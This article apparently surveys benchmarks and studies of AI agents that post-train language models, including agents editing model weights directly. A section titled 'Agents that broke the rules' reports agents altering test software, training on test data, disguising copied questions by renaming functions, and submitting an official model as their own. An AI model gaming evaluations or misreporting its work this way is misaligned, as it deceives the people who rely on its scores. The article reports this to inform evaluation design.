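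The base models score low partly because they answer in the wrong form. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test where random guessing would get 25%, they scored 8.5%. The standard tests also use a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, which a base model may not have learned to handle. The researchers left the template out of the prompted version. On GSM8K, this change may have mattered more than the examples in the prompt, because the standard version of that test already includes ten.

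So much of what the agents achieved was probably elicitation. The researchers expect an agent to reach the 30% range fairly easily just by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers. They kept the test prompts fixed so that an agent could raise the score only through training, but someone who wanted a useful model could start by changing the prompt. This would have helped a lot with Qwen3-4B, which solved 67.7% of HumanEval and 74.4% of GSM8K with examples in its prompt.

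The results were different on BFCL, which tests function calling. The model reads a request and a description of a function, and has to write a call to that function with exactly the right values. Examples in the prompt hardly helped, but training by Opus 4.6 brought the score close to that of the official models. BFCL accounted for more than a third of Opus 4.6's overall gain.

### Beating the official versions on one test

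On some benchmarks, agents did better than the companies that made the models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's instruction-tuned version. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's official version, which the company had trained to use tools. On GPQA, an agent trained Gemma to score 33%, compared with 31% for the official version.

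Official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours. Ten were enough here partly because the agent had to do well on only one test and could let everything else get worse, while Google trained one model to hold conversations, write code, work in many languages and refuse harmful requests. PostTrainBench doesn't measure forgetting, so a model that scores 89% on BFCL might be worse than the base model at other things. BFCL also suits this kind of training because its format is strict and the agent can see immediately whether a call is right.

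The function-calling results look solid, but the two-point lead on GPQA could be due to chance. The test has 448 questions, so a score near 33% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the score was the best of many attempts. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89%, did not get such results reliably. It averaged only 30.8% on BFCL across the four models, probably in part because the judge found it using test data in some runs.

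### Results with newer models

Scores rose quickly as new models came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML 2026 conference, reports a top score of 27.9%. According to the benchmark website's changelog, Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April 2026, and the researchers added GPT-5.5 five days later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the scores but copies them from the public leaderboard without rerunning the tests.

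*TrainExplorer* (2026) has results for more recent agents. The table below covers one base model, which seems to be SmolLM3-3B, judging by the scores of its untrained and official versions. The first agent's score comes from a different study, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), so the conditions may have differed.

| SmolLM3-3B | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.5 |
| Trained by GPT-5.4 | 24.0 |
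| Trained by GPT-5.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 |
| Official version | 44.8 |

GPT-5.4 closed about 48% of the gap between the untrained and official versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79%. The model GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official one on function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, and came within three points of it on science and health advice, but it scored only 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2% for the official version. Opus 4.8's model scored 37.2% on creative writing but only 47.0% on function calling. These results cover one small model rather than the full benchmark, but they suggest that the March scores now understate what agents can do.

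### What the agents chose to do

Every agent in the March study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning. They always used GRPO after a first stage of SFT, with a reward for correct final answers. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. One agent tried DPO once, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

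The researchers point out that examples of SFT are common on the internet, so the agents would have seen many in their own training. SFT is also a sensible first step for such weak models, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The base models solved an average of 1.7% of AIME problems. If a model has that chance of solving a given problem, a group of eight attempts has only a 13% chance of containing a right answer (1 − 0.983⁸).

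More RL didn't lead to a higher overall score. Sonnet 4.6 used RL most and averaged 16.4%, less than the base models scored with examples in their prompts. It had the best HumanEval result of any agent, 42.4%, and HumanEval was one of the tests on which it used RL. But that figure comes from a single run for each base model, so it is weak evidence that RL helped.

The agents varied their data and settings much more than their methods. Opus 4.6 usually wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each job, and sometimes more, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all the weights in about two thirds of its jobs. Most training data came from public collections, but sometimes an agent wrote its own. For example, Opus 4.5 made up health questions and answers to train Gemma for HealthBench. Unlike SEAL's model,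 it had no outer loop to teach it which text was useful.

### Time, reasoning and the harness

Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. Within each harness, agents that worked longer tended to get better results. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

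PostTrainBench also tested shorter time limits. With one hour, agents averaged about 10 to 12%, only a few points above the untrained models. Scores rose with more time, but Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Extra time therefore helps only if the agent has something useful left to try and keeps going. The benchmark's website now has separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 runs in which a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early.

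More reasoning helped one agent and hurt another. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium reasoning effort and 17.2% at high, although it used almost twice as many tokens at high. The researchers suspect that compaction caused the drop, because it happens more often when the record is longer. GPT-5.3 Codex improved from 13.8% at medium to 17.8% at high, using 2.8 times as many tokens.

The choice of harness made an even bigger difference for some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex software but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with many companies' models. The lower score is almost the same as with no training. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 18.1% in Google's harness to 14.9% in OpenCode, while Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code. The OpenCode scores come from single runs, but a 12-point drop is too large to attribute to chance.

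A good harness can't make up for a weak model. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max only 7.4%. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without a working model. Qwen3 Max was also the most expensive agent, at about $910 in API charges for the 28 jobs, compared with $600 to $750 for Opus 4.6 and less than $35 for several of OpenAI's models. Renting the chip adds up to about $30 per job.

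### Giving the agent an engineer's habits

Opus 4.5 lost almost six hours because it didn't check how long its training would take. Experienced engineers do this out of habit, and Yu and colleagues tried to supply such habits from outside. AutoTrainess gives an agent a set of tools and written procedures covering four parts of the job:

- Data: the agent has to look at how the test presents questions before it decides on a format for the training examples. It then checks the examples for duplicates, garbled text and leaked test questions.
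- Training: a standard program replaces the agent's own training code, and the agent has to do a small trial run before a large one. It may use RL only if recent results support it.
- Evaluation: after each round, the agent reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format.
- Planning and records: the agent writes down what it did, what happened and what to try next, along with a measure of success for the next round.

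The table shows average scores on the full benchmark.

| Agent | Without AutoTrainess | With AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The weakest agent gained the most. GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 3.7 points, which is not much more than the difference between Yu and colleagues' score for that agent without AutoTrainess and the 20.2% that *PostTrainBench* reported. Yu and colleagues also used a different chip, the H20. But all three agents improved, which makes the overall result more convincing.

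Yu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, with GPT-5.4 training Qwen3-4B. The full system scored 32.6%, and the agent alone, with no special tools, scored 26.7%. The score was 29.1% without the data tools, 24.1% without planning and records, 24.0% without the evaluation tools and 20.2% without the training tools. The last three did worse than the agent alone, perhaps because the remaining procedures depended on the missing parts. The tools also prevented simple errors. When the agent had to write its own evaluation commands, 22.8% of them failed, compared with 7.6% with the full system.

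In the same study, choosing data close to the test led to a better model in 8 of 26 cases and changing the chat template did in 7 of 31, while DPO and similar methods did in only 1 of 35. This fits the evidence from prompting that much of the available gain comes from matching the test's format. After a successful round, the agents usually kept training the best model so far instead of starting again from the base model, which saves time but preserves earlier mistakes.

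Other teams have added structure to the agent's work. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, DataMaster has the agent explore a tree of alternative datasets and record what worked, while ANDES uses reports on a model's weaknesses to guide the writing of new training data. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of practice jobs. Records of agents doing these jobs can serve as training data, so that the skill is stored in the agent's weights and doesn't depend on instructions in its context.

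### Can agents build an RL pipeline?

Agents can do well on PostTrainBench with SFT alone, so a good score is weak evidence that they could run RL. In online RL, each round of training uses the model's latest attempts at a task. An engineer has to connect the model to the task, collect and score its attempts, and keep the whole system running. *Agent² RL-Bench*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, sets six tasks that range from training with fixed rules to online RL in an interactive environment. It tests five agent systems with six language models.

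The best result was on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text. An agent used SFT to get the model started, then GRPO on the model's own attempts at the tasks, raising the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. On DeepSearchQA, a test of finding answers through search, the gain was 2.75 points, within the margin of error. Switching the agent's language model within the same harness changed the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

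Although the benchmark is about RL, supervised methods usually gave the best final result within the budget. Online RL did so only on ALFWorld. Agents can therefore build a working RL system, at least sometimes, but they don't yet gain much from it on most tasks.

People can make the training easier for an agent by supplying the framework. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes how Codex, running GPT-5.5, created a visual counting task and used RL to train a model with 2 billion weights on it, raising accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. The agent used NVIDIA's RL software and written guidance from the company's engineers. NVIDIA was demonstrating its own product on a task the agent made for the purpose, so the result shows that the pipeline worked but not how useful the trained model is.

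### Agents that broke the rules

In early trials of PostTrainBench, one agent altered the testing software to raise its score, and another downloaded an official instruction-tuned model instead of training the base one. In response, the researchers tightened the instructions and added the judge. After that, agents usually acknowledged the ban on test data at the start of a run, and most found their data elsewhere. But an audit of the more recently added agents still produced 23 flags for training on test data, across five agents.

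Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. Some agents trained directly on the test, and others copied its questions into data that they labelled as newly written. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B after its own attempts at training had failed, and admitted this in a note in its code.

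Some violations may have been mistakes. A public copy of BFCL labels its questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them. The same agent once noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, then did so about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts. The researchers think the rule was no longer in its context by then. NVIDIA gave its agent a written procedure for recovering the goal of a long session, which might help with this kind of forgetting, but not with deliberate copying.

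There is little evidence that more capable agents are generally better at finding ways to cheat, though the researchers take Opus 4.6's record as a warning that they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags, while some much weaker agents had several. Opus 4.6's record does show that a high score is not evidence that an agent followed the rules.

An agent's own account of a gain is hard to trust, because an agent that trains on the test will see its score go up and may report this as real progress. The judge reads the code afterwards, but the researchers acknowledge that it can miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules. It also has to decide unclear cases. The rules let agents look at the test questions, and Opus 4.6 studied which BFCL questions its model got wrong, then wrote training data aimed at those failures. The researchers count this as contamination, although an engineer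 who studies a model's errors and writes similar exercises is doing much the same thing.

Even an agent that follows every rule can overstate its progress by testing each version of its model and keeping the best. AIME 2025 has 30 problems. Suppose an agent makes eight versions of a model, each with a 10% chance of solving any problem. A typical version will solve three, but there is a 79% chance that at least one will solve five or more. If the agent reports that version's score, it will claim 17% or more for a model whose real ability is 10%. Testing the chosen version on held-out problems would correct this.

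The freight company could use such an agent to train a model on its date formats. The company should keep some documents on a computer that the agent can't reach, and test the finished model on them once. That would expose a model that had memorized the answers or scored well by luck. If the agent had substituted a different model, that model might pass the test easily. The company would therefore also have to check that the weights came from the model it supplied.

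## ParetoRSI-Gym: five rounds of training across five subjects

The agents in PostTrainBench trained each model for a single test. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents train a small model in mathematics, code, medicine, finance and science at once, over five rounds. They wanted to know whether an agent could keep improving the model without weakening one ability to strengthen another.

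In economics, a Pareto improvement makes something better and nothing worse. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same. The agents here train a model other than themselves, so the benchmark covers only choosing training data, which is one of the skills that recursive self-improvement would require.

### One round

The agent has about 30 minutes per round and $3 to spend on its own model calls. A round goes as follows:

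1. The agent reads the latest scores and its notes from earlier rounds.
2. It writes a plan that ties each step to a principle in the notes and predicts the effect on the scores.
3. It searches the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and downloads entries. Software rejects any entry that shares a sequence of 13 words with a test question.
4. It selects up to 40,000 entries and 15 million tokens, sets LoRA's rank, learning rate and batch size, and decides which saved version of the model to start from.
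5. Software trains that version with one pass through the data and tests the result.
6. The agent revises its principles in light of the new scores.

Each principle must either be labeled untested or cite a change in scores, which software checks against the record. In one run, Claude Code with Opus 5 trained Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. After the first round, the agent noted that finance had improved and was the only subject in which the model still reasoned at length. It attributed this to a set of ten-option economics questions that had long worked answers, and used more of them in round two. Many of the model's answers then ran past the length limit, so the agent chose shorter examples for round three. Over the three rounds, the finance score rose from 18.8% to 22.4%, 24.4% and then 26.0%.

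The agents relied on scores and short previews more than on reading the data. In 49 of the 50 rounds the researchers logged, the agent didn't open any entry in full.

### What the hidden tests can catch

During a run, the agent sees scores on 950 questions. It can read the questions and the model's wrong answers, but not the correct answers. After the run, the researchers test the saved models on questions the agent never saw.

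The hidden questions for code come from a different benchmark than the visible ones, while those for the other four subjects come from the same benchmarks. The hidden tests can expose a model that memorized answers, but in those four subjects, a model that only learned a benchmark's answer format would do better on both sets.

The researchers report results for the model from the last round and for the model from the round with the best average on the visible tests. A developer could identify that best round without the hidden tests. The table shows the average change in hidden test scores at that round, across five subjects and three base models: Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral's Ministral-3-3B. CheetahClaw is an open-source harness.

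| Agent | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | +2.3 | +9.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 | +3.1% |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.3 | +2.9% |

The results for the first two agents are averages over three random seeds, while CheetahClaw ran once per model. On Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation between seeds was mostly one to three points per subject, so the results for Codex and CheetahClaw are hard to distinguish from no change.

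### One model's results in full

Claude Code's largest gains were on Ministral-3-3B. The table gives hidden-test scores as percentages.

| Subject | Before | Best-looking round | Last round | Change at best-looking round | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.92 | 34.64 | 34.00 | −4.3 | −11% |
| Science | 27.65 | 29.00 | 28.03 | +1.4 | +5% |
| Medicine | 23.65 | 38.46 | 36.77 | +14.8 | +63% |
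| Finance | 17.62 | 19.63 | 19.87 | +2.0 | +11% |
| Code | 26.69 | 39.26 | 38.75 | +12.6 | +47% |
| Average | 26.9 | 32.2 | 31.5 | +5.3 | +23% |

Scores in medicine and code improved a great deal, while mathematics scores fell. Claude Code's average gain was 5.3 points on this model and 1.7 on Qwen3-4B, which implies almost no gain on Olmo.

The relative figures divide each change by the starting score, so a point counts for more where the model started low. This is why the same result can be reported as +2.3 points or +9.2%, and why CheetahClaw's average change was negative in points but positive in relative terms. It gained 9.8 points in medicine on Ministral, a 41% improvement, but lost at least 16 points in mathematics on Olmo, a drop of only about 23%.

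Some of the medical gain is elicitation. Before training, Ministral often didn't end its answers with the letter of an option, which the test requires. Wang and colleagues don't measure how much of the 14.8-point gain came from learning to do so. If all of it did, excluding it would lower Claude Code's overall average from +2.3 points to about +1.3, and from +9.2% to about +5%. Training a copy of Ministral on the answer format alone would give a better estimate.

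### Why mathematics fell

In the first round of Claude Code's run on Olmo, the mathematics score fell by 20.1 points, which the researchers traced to the length of the training examples. Claude Code had chosen solutions of at most 5,000 characters, partly to fit more examples into the token limit. Olmo does better at mathematics when it writes long answers, and the short examples taught it to write less.

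In round two, the agent started again from the original model and trained it on examples with long reasoning. The score rose above its starting level with a seventh as many entries as in round one. The training settings were the same in both rounds, so the change in data almost certainly caused the improvement. The loss on Ministral may have had another cause.

A better selection was possible within the same token limit. When a person chose from entries an agent had found, Ministral's mathematics score rose to 65.7%, but its science score fell from 27.7% to 19.7%. The person's selection also raised mathematics and lowered science on Qwen3-4B, where the average score was slightly below Claude Code's.

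Other projects report similar trade-offs. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes six rounds of training a model to reason about robot tasks, in which a gain in one ability often came with a loss in another. In *Piccolo* (2026), rearranging a model's input, without any training, raised its score on one test by 1.14 points and lowered its score on another by 3.00.

### When the best round comes early

One of Claude Code's runs on Ministral reached a Pareto improvement, but the agent couldn't maintain it. The table shows how many points hidden scores changed from the original model.

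| Round | Started from | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | +3.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +10.0 |
| 2 | Round 1 | +3.8 | +2.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 | +11.8 |
| 3 | Round 1 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.4 |
| 4 | Round 3 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +16.7 | +2.0 | +12.1 |
| 5 | Original | −1.8 | −0.5 | +11.3 | +3.0 | +11.3 |

After the medicine score fell in round two, the agent went back to the round-one model and replaced the medical training data. Scores in all five subjects were then higher than at the start, although only the gains in medicine and code were too large to attribute to chance. In round four, the agent continued from that model, and scores fell in all five subjects. For round five, the agent went back to the original model and ended with a lower average than in round three.

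In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the best-looking round came before the last. This is weak evidence of decline, because if the five rounds differed only by luck, the best-looking one would still come before the last four times in five, or about seven times in nine. It does suggest that the later rounds brought no reliable improvement. The hidden scores are better evidence of losses, since 24 of the 35 in those seven combinations were lower after the last round than after the best-looking one.

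Forgetting may explain some of this, because a model that continues from an earlier round also inherits any damage. But agents run out of useful changes even when they start from the same base model every time. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents and six benchmarks, training for one benchmark at a time. The agents improved on their first valid attempt in 58% of the 24 searches. Of the searches that continued past their best score, 78% ended lower, which works out to 18 of 23, and the rest only matched it.

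In He, Sun and colleagues' *AutoSFT* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 completed 32 rounds, again starting from the same base model each time. The ninth was the best, and the next 23 brought no improvement. In every round, the agent changed only the proportions of different kinds of data and never repaired an example or wrote a new one. Its context also filled with output from training and testing, so the harness had to compact it ten times.

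### Changing only the harness

He and colleagues got better results by dividing the work. They added four agents that examined the training data, the model's failures, the training signals and the history of earlier rounds, and each proposed a change. With these agents, the best score on IFEval, the test of following instructions, was 67.1% in 30 rounds. A single agent with the same time limit reached 62.4% in 50 rounds.

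Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the harness by having the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Max, train Qwen3-4B in three harnesses. At the best-looking round, the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw.

These are single runs, so the order of the three could be partly luck. More than half of Codex's average gain came from a 13.2-point gain in code. In the main experiment, when Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol to train the Qwen model, the code score had a standard deviation of 6.9 points between seeds. That pairing gained only 0.3 points on average, and it would be surprising if DeepSeek's smaller "Flash" model were that much better at the job than GPT-5.6 Sol.

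*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which averages two runs per task, provides firmer evidence for the harness. Its harness makes the agent identify the model's main weakness, compare published fixes, and try the chosen one on a small scale first. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 47.0% to 51.8%, while the same Opus model in the new harness raised it to 69.6%. Across 11 tasks, the harness gained an average of 18.3 points, but it trained a separate model for each task and had up to 24 hours on the equivalent of eight H20 chips.

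### LLMZero: changing the settings during training

The agents in ParetoRSI-Gym choose the data for supervised fine-tuning. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZero*, instead keep the data and rewards fixed and let an agent change the settings of a reinforcement learning run as it proceeds. The system, from Amazon, repeats four steps:

1. A search rule picks a saved version of the model, balancing promising versions against ones it has explored less.
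2. An agent studies graphs and figures from the training so far, such as the rewards, the length of responses and how far the model has drifted from the original.
3. It proposes new settings and a point from which to resume, and training continues with GRPO.
4. Every 15 minutes, another agent compares the run with the best one so far and decides whether to stop it.

One run trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about music theory. After the first phase, the model scored 70.0% on the validation questions, which guide the search. The agent then lowered the learning rate and doubled the penalty for drifting from the original model, among other changes, and the score fell to 67.2%. The agent concluded that the new settings were too cautious. It reversed most of them, and the score rose to 83.0%. A final phase raised the validation score to 87.0%, but the score on the held-out test stayed at 82.2%.

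The next table compares LLMZero with two alternatives on held-out questions. Random search tries eight sets of settings and keeps each fixed throughout training. The general agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can also change settings and return to earlier versions, but it plans its own work instead of following LLMZero's procedure. LLMZero used the older Opus 4.5.

| Task | Before | Random search | General agent | LLMZero, first 8 runs | LLMZero, full search |
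|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 51.4 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 58.5 |

The general agent made six to nine attempts per task before the researchers stopped it because of the cost of its model calls, so the column for eight runs is the fairest comparison. LLMZero did better than the agent on all four tasks, though only by 0.4 points in chemistry, where random search beat both.

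The comparison matches the number of attempts but not the computing time. On music theory, LLMZero's first eight runs took about 3,600 chip-hours and the general agent's six took about 600. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim a win at equal computing time.

The quality of the agent's reasoning did matter. In a smaller experiment on the music questions, the system scored 61.5% when Opus 4.8 chose the settings and 39.5% when the weaker Haiku 4.5 chose them. Ordinary training without search scored 44.0%. When Opus could see only the rewards, the system scored 49.5%.

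It is less clear that the settings have to adapt to each task. The researchers reused the music run's schedule unchanged on the other three tasks. It scored 41.3% in chemistry, slightly better than LLMZero's own search, and almost matched the search in general science, but reached only 36.2% on the biomedical questions.

Each task had its own model, so the experiments don't show whether training for music theory made a model worse at chemistry. The search also didn't always select the model with the best test score. In general science, a model from the second phase scored 59.3% on the held-out test, but the search selected a later model that scored 58.5% because the later model had done better on the validation questions.

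## Models that edit weights without training

In all the earlier cases where a model's weights changed, gradient descent computed the new values. SEAL's model wrote its own training text and LLMZero's agents chose the learning rate, but neither chose the value of any individual weight. In November 2026, two research groups had a language model choose weight values itself, using ordinary code.

The first result came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 2 November, when Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model. Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) reported that a model with 27 billion weights had improved itself in a similar way.

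### A small model that couldn't stop

The MIT group chose Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million weights. The model reasons before it answers, and on mathematics problems it often repeated the same passage until it reached the token limit. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that in a first trial, 85 of 96 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

The researchers gave Astra a Python workspace where it could read and change the small model's weights and run the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. Astra traced the loops to layers 15 and 19. Each layer adds its results to the list of numbers that represents a token, and these two were adding something that kept the repetition going. Astra weakened that contribution by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. According to Inc. Russia, the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

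| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |

Out of every 100 answers, about 60 more finished and about 40 more were correct than before. The model could have improved this much without learning any mathematics if it could already solve those problems but had been failing to stop.

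A second experiment supports this reading. When the researchers asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, Gemma's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. Takehi and colleagues conclude that this kind of editing can remove obstacles to an ability the model already has, but can't necessarily create a new one.

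### How to weaken a direction

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. It has thousands of entries in a real model, but two are enough to show how the edit works.

If the hidden states average (1, 2) in answers that finish and (4, 6) in answers that don't, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8).

Now let a layer produce the output v = (10, 5). The amount of v that lies along u is

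u · v = 0.6×10 + 0.8×5 = 10

So v is made up of 10u, which is (6, 8), and a remainder of (4, −3) at right angles to u. Weakening the direction by half turns (6, 8) into (3, 4) and leaves the remainder alone, so the output becomes (7, 1). If α is the fraction to remove, the general rule is

v′ = v − α(u · v)u

To make the change permanent, the editor applies the same rule to W, the grid of weights that produces the output:

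W′ = W − αuuᵀW

The layer's output then has a smaller component along u for every prompt. The change has the same form as a LoRA update with r = 1, but u comes from averaging hidden states and the editor picks α.

An α of 1 removes the direction completely, and a larger value reverses it. With α at 5, the 10u in the example becomes −40u. One of the 27-billion-weight model's best edits used an α of 5.

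### What happened in a session

At the start of each session, Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and its graded answers to 256 practice math problems. On each turn, the model could either run Python code, answer practice problems, or read its hidden states on chosen texts. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. Software blocked gradients, optimizers, edits to the input and output layers, and edits that only multiplied a whole grid of weights by one number.

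In practice, the model edited and tested a copy of itself, while the weights it used for reasoning stayed the same throughout.

To test an edit, the model used what the researchers call a paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. If the original gets one of three answers to a problem right and the edited version gets two, that problem counts as +1/3, and the result is the average over all problems. The same seed can produce different answers even with identical weights, so a change in one answer means very little.

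One early session went as follows:

1. The practice answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 80.5% ran out of room. Of those that finished, 96% were right. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.
2. It compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers, then tried edits at layers 56 and 48, late in the network, where the two differed most. Most tests showed these edits doing harm. In one, six answers went from right to wrong and only one went the other way.
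3. It moved to layer 8, computed a new direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of it from the two grids through which that layer writes its output.
4. It tested this edit on 20, 30 and 39 problems. The edited version did better by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. These tests were not independent, because each one included all the problems from the one before.
5. It had used all 20 of its runs, and it submitted the edit.

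The researchers then tested the edited model on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

In an earlier session, the practice answers had the longer limit, which slowed each test so much that the model managed only five paired tests. Its edit helped on ten looping problems it had picked but not on a broader set of thirty, and the model decided to withdraw the edit.

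### Eight more sessions

Fan and colleagues next added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, software tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model had no access to. The model saw the result and chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. It could also compare up to four edits at a time. The table lists all eight sessions under these rules, with changes in percentage points.

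| Session | Edit | Decision | Change on reserved problems | Accuracy on held-out problems | Change on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a fading setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | +2.5 | 57.8% | +0.5 |
| 2 | Reversed a direction in layer 63 | Submitted | +6.6 | 61.3% | +4.0 |
| 3 | None kept | Withdrew | – | – | – |
| 4 | None kept | Withdrew | – | – | – |
| 5 | Raised a decay rate in layer 62 | Withdrew | +0.2 | – | – |
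| 6 | Lowered a decay rate in 9 layers | Withdrew | +0.2 | – | – |
| 7 | None kept | Withdrew | – | – | – |
| 8 | Raised a fading setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +2.5 | 63.8% | +6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be luck, but the half-point gain in session 1 could easily be. Two sessions under an earlier version of these rules produced no edit. In all, the model submitted four edits in 12 sessions, and two of them raised accuracy by more than about one point.

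The best edit, made in Session 8, changed a setting called the time-step bias rather than a direction. It raised the bias by 0.5 in the 48 of the model's 64 layers where attention works through a running summary of the text, in which older material gradually fades. According to the model's explanation, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. An edit in Session 1 had raised the same bias by much more, but in only seven layers and with no clear benefit.

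The check on reserved problems stopped two useless edits but didn't show which edit was best. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 got the same score, although one turned out to be worth 0.5 points and the other 6.6. The check's results had a standard error of more than a point, and it used the shorter token limit, which may favour different edits.

### Whether the gains build on one another

Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that "over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rises". In their graph, they treat each submitted edit as replacing the one before, so the accuracy of the model in use rises from 57.8% to 61.3% and then to 63.8%.

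But every session started from the original weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that the gains are therefore not cumulative. Session 8 didn't build on session 2's edit, and the sessions differed only in the random seed for the model's turns. In the opposite order, the same sessions would show accuracy falling from 63.8% to 61.3% and then 57.8%. Three different results in random order have a one-in-six chance of running from lowest to highest.

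The rule of always replacing the last edit also matters. A developer who used the reserved problems to choose between edits would have kept session 2's edit (6.6 points), rejected session 8's (2.5 points), and ended up with the worse of the two.

The sessions are better evidence that a model can find a useful edit if it gets several independent tries. Testing whether the gains compound would require the edited model to run the next session on its own weights, which Fan and colleagues leave for future work. The model might have less to gain each time, since fewer of its answers would run out of tokens.

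### More finished answers

The 27-billion-weight model's gains also look like elicitation. Before any edit, 33.6% of its answers to the held-out problems ran out of tokens. With session 8's edit this fell to 26.1%, and with session 2's to 28.8%. We can use these figures to work out how often a finished answer was right:

| Version | Finished answers | Right answers | Right among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
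| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Session 2's edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8's edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The edited models finished more answers, and the share of finished answers that were correct (last column) stayed the same. This doesn't completely rule out better reasoning, because the problems on which the models used to run out of tokens were probably harder than average, but the gains can be explained without it. Much of what agents achieved in PostTrainBench also came from getting a model to finish its answers properly.

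Raising the token limit might have been a simpler way to get some of this gain. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones had simply run out of tokens, and many would probably have finished with more. But the edit doesn't make answers longer or more expensive, which is useful to someone running the model every day.

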